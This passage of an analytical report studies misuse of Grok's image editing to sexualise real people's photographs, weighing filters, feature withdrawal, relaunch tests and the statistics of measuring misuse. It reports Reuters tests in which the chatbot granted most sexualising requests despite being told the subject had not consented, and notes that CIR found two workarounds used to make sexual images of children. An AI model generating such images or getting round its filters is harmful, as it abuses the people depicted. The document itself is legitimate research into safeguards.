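A filter disrupts legitimate users least if it refuses only abusive requests. AI Forensics' measurements suggest that such a filter probably helped on X's public account, but Grok's safeguards were weak elsewhere. In the Reuters test, the chatbot produced sexualised pictures in response to 45 of 55 requests (82%) on 14–16 January and 29 of 43 (67%) on 27–28 January. With so few requests, the difference could be due to chance. The reporters had often told Grok that the person in the photograph was vulnerable or had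 not consented.

CIR and Fontana et al. disagree about how simple a filter can be. CIR found repeated or similar wording in more than half of its requests and concluded that blocking those phrases would quickly stem the abuse. Fontana et al. argue that filters for explicit words miss too much. Only 42% of their confirmed cases involved a request to remove clothing or increase nudity. Many others combined smaller changes to clothing, pose or setting that might be harmless in a different picture.

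Both may be right about their own samples. CIR searched by keyword, which favours requests with similar wording, and did so before X announced its filter. By February, the filter had probably blocked many of the crudest requests and left the subtler ones. Filtering by a list of phrases therefore makes sense for the first few hours. After that, the provider needs to check the original photograph, the request and the finished picture together before anyone sees the result.

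Any filter also needs upkeep. On 9 January, CIR's analysts took 15 minutes to find two workarounds that people were using to make sexual images of children.

A stricter filter will refuse some people who only want to edit pictures of themselves. In Fontana and colleagues' sample, users presented themselves as the person pictured in only 3.7% of the confirmed cases. That suggests the filter would refuse few such people, although the existing filter may already have put off others like them.

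### Closing every route at once

X's first restriction covered requests to the @Grok account. Gold reported in *After ‘digital undressing’ criticism, Elon Musk’s Grok limits some image generation* that anyone could still use the "Edit image" button. CIR found that people could use Grok's website without logging in, paying or proving their age.

The law may have encouraged this uneven protection. In January, AI Forensics pointed out that the European Union's Digital Services Act covered X but not Grok's own app and website, and CIR saw a similar gap in Britain's Online Safety Act. Such gaps give a company under pressure from regulators a reason to secure the regulated service first and leave the others for later.

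Closing every route disrupts legitimate users more, because many use the private app for things that harm nobody. A provider can reduce that disruption by withdrawing one function everywhere instead of every function in one place. xAI could have switched off the editing of uploaded photographs on X, the app and the website while still letting people make pictures of imaginary scenes. This would have protected private individuals better than celebrities, because users could still have asked for well-known people by name.

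A provider can block misuse only on its own services. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) maps 11 kinds of technology that help people make or spread faked intimate images. These include the models, the sites that host the pictures, search engines, app stores, payment companies and the communities where people help one another. When one model or app disappears, the rest of the system remains and another soon takes its place. Ding and colleagues call for research on how action against one part affects the others.

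That is a reason for companies to act together, but a weak excuse for a single company to do nothing. In the Reuters test, some large competitors already refused the plainest requests. Fewer casual users will switch to the remaining tools if those tools are less convenient.

### Old pictures and the length of the absence

While a feature is unavailable, the provider can remove the abusive pictures users have already made. This gives returning users fewer examples to copy and helps protect the people pictured. The best evidence for removal comes from the German forum experiment, in which removing hostile comments made later comments less hostile.

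The provider should hide the pictures from the public, because legitimate users lose very little when it does. It should also keep its records, because victims and investigators may need the material as evidence. In January, the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents and data on Grok until the end of 2026, according to AI Forensics.

Removal often fails because nobody looks for the pictures. IBTimes UK reported that xAI took down sexualised images on Grok's site in June after journalists had found them. Waiting for complaints works less well than searching. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 audit of X in which researchers reported pictures as non-consensual nudity and X removed none of them within three weeks. When the researchers reported pictures for breach of copyright instead, X removed them quickly.

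Users may behave better if the provider also says publicly what it has removed than if it removes the pictures without comment. This is based on the experiments in which pedestrians saw a stranger restore order.

The evidence gives less support to a long absence. It gives habits time to fade, but blocked Wikipedia editors who came back after longer blocks were no less likely to reoffend, and Kiwi Farms kept growing after a 19-day closure. A short absence doesn't stop users from moving elsewhere either, since MrDeepfakes opened a week after Reddit banned r/deepfakes. Every additional week does the same harm to legitimate users, whether or not it reduces misuse.

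The date of relaunch should therefore depend on when the repair is finished. O'Brien and colleagues warn that contracts may require a company to keep its service running for a minimum share of the time, which could push it to restore a dangerous model too soon. They recommend that these contracts include exceptions for emergencies. Protests by Replika's customers created similar pressure and helped to bring back erotic role-play within two months.

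### Repairs, first users and visibility

Relaunching a feature unchanged gives returning misusers what they had before. The best evidence for changing a service before relaunch comes from Parler, where posts were less toxic after it reopened with stricter rules. For AI, the evidence is the improvement on Grok's public account, though that account never fully closed.

A repair can fail without anyone noticing. X announced its new restrictions on 14 January, and within two days Reuters was getting sexualised pictures from the chatbot. Outside testers could have found the failure before the announcement with a few dozen requests on each route. They would need to repeat the test after every upgrade, because limits that worked on the old model may not work on the new one.

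If the provider readmits everyone at once, any remaining fault can cause problems on a large scale. Admitting people in stages lets the provider stop after the first group, but it makes some legitimate users wait. The order of admission also matters. In the hypothetical tool with 1,000 users, admitting the keenest people first pushed misuse past the tipping point, while admitting a random sample did not. This is a theoretical argument for random invitations, and it depends on thresholds that may not exist for AI misuse.

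O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping lists of approved users, such as hospitals or known business customers, who retain access when others lose it. This is safer during an emergency, but it is a poor test of a relaunch because approved users are unlikely to behave like the public.

Showing outputs privately would probably reduce both harm and copying. Nearby examples seem to matter most, so the first thing to change is the public reply, which put the @Grok account's pictures right below other people's posts. A provider could show each picture only to the person who asked for it, and check it again if that person decides to post it.

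If outputs were private, users would lose some of the fun of making pictures together in public. Outsiders would also lose sight of the misuse, since almost every independent count of Grok's misuse relies on its public account. A company could then hide misuse instead of reducing it. Private outputs are defensible only if the provider monitors them and publishes the results while protecting ordinary users' privacy.

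Stating the rules takes almost no effort. The r/science experiment supports listing specific violations where people are about to write, although the message in that experiment also attracted more newcomers and so may have increased the number of violations.

X tried a more distant warning. In its first official response to the scandal, on 3 January, it threatened suspension and legal consequences for people who made illegal content. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reported that the company announced no change to the tool. Four days later, CIR collected its 1,625 requests in an hour. The warning plainly did not end the abuse. It may have deterred some people, but there is no matching count from before the warning to compare.

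### Stopping repeat requesters

Fontana and colleagues' sample allows a rough estimate of what action against individuals could achieve. The 170 repeat requesters accounted for 857 of the 1,526 confirmed cases, among 50,041 conversations. If X had stopped all 170 before they began, and nobody had replaced them, the misuse rate would have been:

(1,526 − 857) / 50,041 = 669 / 50,041 ≈ 1.3%

That is less than half of the actual 3.05%. But X could not have known in advance who would offend repeatedly. If it had stopped each of them after their first case, those 170 first cases would remain. Other assumptions change the result further:

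| Action | Cases remaining | Misuse rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,526 | 3.05% |
| Stop all 170 before their first case | 669 | 1.34% |
| Stop all 170 after their first case | 839 | 1.68% |
| The same, but a third of the prevented cases return through new accounts | 1,068 | 2.13% |
| Stop only the nine most active people, after their first case | 1,226 | 2.45% |

The calculation keeps the number of conversations the same, as if people made a harmless picture whenever X prevented an abusive one. Excluding those conversations hardly changes the rates.

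The real effect could be smaller for several reasons. X might take days to confirm a case, and a determined person can make many pictures in that time. Someone who loses access on X could move to Grok's website, which would lower the rate on X without lowering total misuse. If the most active users were making pictures that others wanted, someone else might start making them instead.

It could also be larger, because some of the 669 people with a single recorded case probably had others that were not in the sample. Closing accounts publicly might also deter other people. The researchers conclude that targeted restrictions could reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

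CIR suggests paying particular attention to new accounts that make many sexualised requests. Of the 20 most prolific accounts it identified, 14 had joined before 2025, so a rule aimed only at new accounts would miss most of them. Owners of older accounts may have more to lose from a ban. CIR's table gives at least a rough location for 16 of the 20, which could help the police, although such data can be wrong.

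Mistaken bans are the main harm to legitimate users. Fontana and colleagues' software flagged 2,643 conversations, and a human reviewer rejected 1,117 of those flags. A provider that banned people based on the software's flags alone would punish many who had done nothing wrong. It could block a suspicious picture automatically, since that is mild and reversible, and have a person review the case before closing an account. Users would also need a way to appeal.

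### Punishing the many or letting a norm form

Critics of withdrawal can argue that it punishes many people for what a few do. Removal may also make misuse harder to monitor. After MrDeepfakes closed, posting continued on other forums, where the provider of a withdrawn tool has no records and cannot close accounts. Banning r/ChatGPTJailbreak also removed a place where AI companies could learn about weaknesses in their filters.

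These are good arguments against closing a feature when misuse is rare and the provider can act against individuals. They were much weaker in early January. Conger and colleagues found that sexualised pictures of women then made up a large share of the public account's images. Misuse may also shrink when it moves out of sight, because some people will not follow it there.

The argument against delaying withdrawal is that each day a feature stays open, more people see misuse and come to regard it as normal. Threshold models show how a delay could make the problem permanent, and comment-section experiments show that nearby examples influence people's behaviour.

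But repeat requesters accounted for most of the confirmed cases in the later Grok data, so those data do not suggest that everyone who joined the January surge had acquired a lasting habit. This doesn't refute the argument, because the paywall and the filter may have suppressed a norm that would otherwise have survived. The data do suggest that a burst of open misuse need not become permanent if the company then restricts the tool.

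Whether to remove a feature or filter it depends largely on how good the filter is. Suppose a feature produces 1,000 misuses a day, and people turn to other tools to carry out 30% of the misuses the company blocks. Removing the feature then prevents 700 misuses a day overall. A filter that blocks 80% of misuses prevents 560 overall, so removal would prevent only 140 more, which may not justify taking the feature from everyone. If the filter blocks only 20%, it prevents 140 overall, and removal would prevent 560 more.

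In the first Reuters test, Grok failed to produce a sexualised picture for 10 of 55 requests, or 18%. The reporters' requests may not resemble those of real misusers, but the result is close to that of the weaker filter in this example. The result supports switching off the editing of real people's photographs on that route until the safeguards worked, even though most of its users may have meant no harm.

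## How can a provider tell whether a relaunch has worked?

The fairest test of a relaunch is how much more misuse there is than there would have been if the feature had stayed closed. Legitimate users gain from having the feature back, so a provider might accept a small increase. It should decide before the relaunch how large an increase would make it withdraw the feature again, because afterwards it will be tempted to judge the relaunch by whichever figure has improved.

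### What to count

| Measure | Why it can mislead by itself |
|---|---|
| Misuse rate | It falls when harmless use grows, even if people make as many abusive pictures as before |
| Misuse volume | It falls when fewer people use the tool at all, even if the tool grants abusive requests as freely as before |
| Number of misusers | Someone who makes 100 abusive pictures counts the same as someone who makes one, and a banned user with a new account counts twice |
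| Share of misusers who are first-timers | It rises when old misusers leave, even if no more newcomers join in |
| Activity on other routes and sites | It can rise because other tools have improved |

Suppose a tool has 100 misusers, 20 of them first-timers. If the provider bans 60 of the 80 repeat misusers, the share of first-timers rises from 20% to 50%, although there are still 20 of them.

The provider also needs to count the abusive requests that the tool refuses, because abusive pictures can become less common either when the filter improves or when users make fewer abusive requests. Suppose people make 1,000 abusive requests a week and the tool grants 300. If it later grants only 100 of 1,000, the filter has improved but users are trying as often as before. If people make only 333 requests and the tool still grants 30% of them, it also produces about 100 abusive pictures, but the drop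 comes entirely from users making fewer requests.

### First-time misusers who saw misuse

The most direct sign of contagion is a rise in first-time misuse among people who had already seen others misuse the feature. This measure excludes people who misused the feature before the provider withdrew it, since they already had the idea before the new feed, and people who saw no misuse, since they can't have copied it.

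To tell whether a relaunch has worked, the provider has to know whether each account misused the feature before the relaunch, when its owner first saw an abusive picture, and when they first asked for one. A public sample isn't enough, because it can miss earlier misuse. Fontana and colleagues began collecting Grok conversations on 19 February, so someone who had made abusive pictures in January could look like a newcomer.

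Suppose 60 of 10,000 users who saw abusive pictures later make their first abusive picture, compared with 20 of 10,000 who saw none. Copying might explain all 40 extra cases or hardly any, because people who see such pictures may already resemble those who make them. In Quelle and colleagues' study of moves to Bluesky, similarity explained up to 93% of the apparent influence. If it explained 93% here, copying would account for about three of the 40 cases.

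A provider can get a better answer by randomizing who sees the pictures. It shouldn't show anyone abuse on purpose, but it could keep all AI-made pictures of real people out of the feeds of a randomly chosen tenth of users. If a smaller share of those users than of other users then starts misusing the tool, similarity between users can't explain the difference.

### How many conversations are enough?

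Suppose a provider wants to know whether a repair has cut the misuse rate from 3% to 1.5%. It takes a random sample of conversations from users with the old version and another from users with the repaired one. The usual standard is 80% power at the 5% level. This means an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, and a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The number of conversations needed in each group is:

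n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.03 and p₂ is 0.015, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% significance level and the 80% power. The result is about 1,530 conversations per group.

That figure assumes that every conversation is independent of the others. In reality, someone who has made one abusive request is more likely to make another, so ten conversations with one person contain less information than ten with different people. In the Grok sample, each person had about 2.5 conversations on average. If the correlation between one person's conversations is 0.3, on a scale where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they are always alike, the sample has to grow by this factor:

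1 + (2.5 − 1) × 0.3 = 1.45

The provider then needs about 2,220 conversations per group, from nearly 900 users. The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, since Fontana and colleagues don't report one. The formula also treats all users as about equally active. If the standard deviation of conversations per user is as large as the average, the factor is 2.2 and the provider needs about 3,370 conversations per group.

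Even so, these are small samples. Fontana and colleagues collected about 1,400 image conversations a day, so they could have gathered 2,220 in less than two days. But the misuse rate varied from day to day, so a provider should spread its sample over several weeks. Detecting a smaller improvement, such as a fall from 3% to 2.5%, would take about 16,800 conversations per group, even if they were all independent.

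### False alarms when misuse is rare

People can't read every conversation, so a provider has to use software to look for misuse. In the Grok study, a human reviewer confirmed misuse in 1,526 of the 2,643 conversations that the software had flagged. The other 1,117 were false alarms. They made up only 2.3% of the roughly 48,500 conversations that were not misuse, but 42% of the flags, because true misuse was rare.

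False alarms also make progress look smaller than it is. If the true misuse rate halved and the software kept wrongly flagging 2.3% of harmless conversations, the share of flagged conversations would fall only from 5.3% to 3.8%. A provider that counted flags would report a 28% fall instead of a 50% one. If the true misuse rate fell to 0.1%, about 96% of the flags would be false.

Missed cases are harder to find because nobody reviews them. Fontana and colleagues tested the software on 100 conversations it had flagged and 100 it had not, and concluded that it missed very few cases. But the full set had 47,398 unflagged conversations, so one missed case among the 100 they checked would correspond to about 470 overall, which would raise the misuse rate from 3.05% to about 4%. A provider should have people check many more than 100 unflagged conversations.

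Reviewers also disagree. Three people labelled the 200 test conversations, and they sometimes differed over whether a picture was intimate or showed a real person. The researchers had one person review all 2,643 flagged conversations to limit how many people saw disturbing material. If a provider used a lenient reviewer before the withdrawal and a strict one after the relaunch, misuse would seem to rise. The provider can prevent this by running the same version of the software on pictures from both periods, mixing them together, and hiding their dates from reviewers.

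### When users see one another's pictures

Comparing two groups of users works only if neither group's behavior affects the other. When users see one another's pictures, the groups often do affect each other, which statisticians call interference.

Suppose a provider wants to test whether making pictures private reduces misuse. The misuse rate is 3% when all pictures are public and would be 2% if all were private. The provider makes pictures private for a randomly chosen half of its users. Both halves still see the same feed, which now contains about half as many abusive pictures, so the misuse rate settles near 2.5% in both. The provider finds no difference between the halves and concludes that privacy doesn't help, although making everyone's pictures private would have cut misuse by a third.

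The solution is to randomise whole communities or regions, so that most of what people see comes from others in the same group. *Network Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2026) credits Ugander and colleagues with proposing this method for social networks, and Eckles, Karrer and Ugander with showing that it reduces the bias under certain assumptions. The method works best when people have many ties within their cluster and few outside it, according to *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026). On a site such as X, where people reply across borders, groups of accounts that often reply to each other may therefore make better clusters than countries.

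Randomising communities takes much more data, because members of a community resemble one another. If each community supplies 1,000 conversations, and conversations within a community have a correlation of 0.01, the sample has to be about 11 times as large. To detect the fall from 3% to 1.5%, each group would need about 16,800 conversations from 17 communities. Even with more conversations from each community, each group would still need at least 16 communities. A provider that compared one country with another could not get a reliable answer however many conversations it checked.

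*Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026) shows how to separate a measure's direct effect from its effect through other people. In the experiment, researchers grouped users by who had mentioned whom and assigned whole clusters at random. A second random step gave some users many neighbours who were due to get the celebrities' anti-hate messages, and others few. An AI provider could similarly restore a feature to 20% of members in some communities and 80% in others. If people with access misused it more often in the 80% communities, that would be good evidence that other people's use affects their own.

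### Opening one region at a time

A provider that plans to relaunch in stages can learn more by choosing the order of the regions at random. It can't simply compare misuse of the feature itself, because regions that are still waiting have none. It needs a measure that covers every tool, such as reports of faked intimate pictures to police and helplines. In this invented example, a news story also raises reports everywhere by 15 in weeks 5–8:

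| Weekly reports per million people | Region A (opens in week 1) | Region B (opens in week 5) | Region C (opens in week 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the relaunch | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Weeks 1–4 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Weeks 5–8 | 75 | 65 | 55 |
| Weeks 9–12 | 60 | 60 | 40 |

By weeks 5–8, reports in region A have risen by 35. Region C shows that 15 of these would have come without the relaunch, so the relaunch added 20, up from 10 in the first four weeks. In region B, the number of extra reports also grew from 10 to 20, but a month later, so the growth depends on how long the feature has been open rather than on the date.

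Copying would produce this pattern, but it could also arise if people only gradually noticed that the feature was back. Counting how many first-time misusers had already seen misuse would help distinguish the two explanations. If region B had started with 20 extra reports instead of 10, its users might have learnt from people in region A before getting access themselves.

The provider should compare newly opened regions only with those still waiting to open. Reports rose by 25 in both region A and region B between weeks 1–4 and weeks 5–8. If the provider used A as the comparison for B, it would conclude that opening B had no effect.

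Three regions are too few for a firm conclusion, and some people in region C would probably get around the restriction. But many companies already phase their launches by country, so choosing the order at random would require little change to their plans.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can test a tool's safeguards by sending it requests, as Reuters did with Grok. They can also sample public outputs and watch the forums where users might go. But they can't see private sessions, refused requests or who saw which picture, so they can't tell whether people are copying misuse they saw or earlier misusers have returned.

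The European Union's Digital Services Act could give them some of this information. It requires very large platforms and search engines to assess the risks of their services, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

The published reports are of limited use for judging a relaunch. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, note that the reports don't address whether companies are keeping users safe. X's 2026 risk assessment acknowledges that AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce, but mostly treats such imagery as something people make elsewhere. Auditors sometimes challenge a company's argument. Pornhub, for example, refused to check ages across its whole site, partly on the grounds that users would move to less safe sites, and its auditor rejected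 that reasoning.

*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, by the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two ways researchers can ask for data under the EU's Digital Services Act. For public data, they apply directly to the company under Article 40(12). For internal data, under Article 40(4), a national regulator must first vet them. To pass, they must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, keep the data secure and show that they need it to study risks in the EU.

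Researchers have had trouble getting public data from X. When X refused to give Fontana and colleagues data, they collected conversations through their own ten accounts, which probably broke X's rules. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, and gave it 90 working days to fix the problem, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

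Researchers have been able to apply for platforms' internal data since 28 October 2025. The DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) describes a team that applied for TikTok data that day and learnt almost four months later that its application had failed on five of seven points. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, some of them about AI features.

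Accounts conflict about what has happened since then. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, summarised a conference talk on 16 September and wrote that regulators had not yet approved any application. But 12 days earlier, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, wrote that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google's AI summaries. AlgorithmWatch may have applied but not received any data. Either way, vetted access was still rare at best.

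If regulators approve applications for data access, researchers could ask for records of the companies' own experiments. Bruns reports that researchers requested such data while the access rules were under discussion. For an AI feature, these records might show which users got it back first and how their behaviour differed from those still waiting.

These rules will also apply to ChatGPT, Reddit and the gaming platform Roblox, which have until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Researchers could then ask Reddit for the records needed to study what happens when it restores a banned subreddit or lifts a quarantine. ChatGPT counts as a search engine under the Act, and Vermeulen and Lemoine say it is unclear how far the duties extend to ordinary chats. The Commission did not add Grok's own app and website in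 August, so researchers may still be unable to get data on private sessions, where some of the misuse of Grok may have moved.
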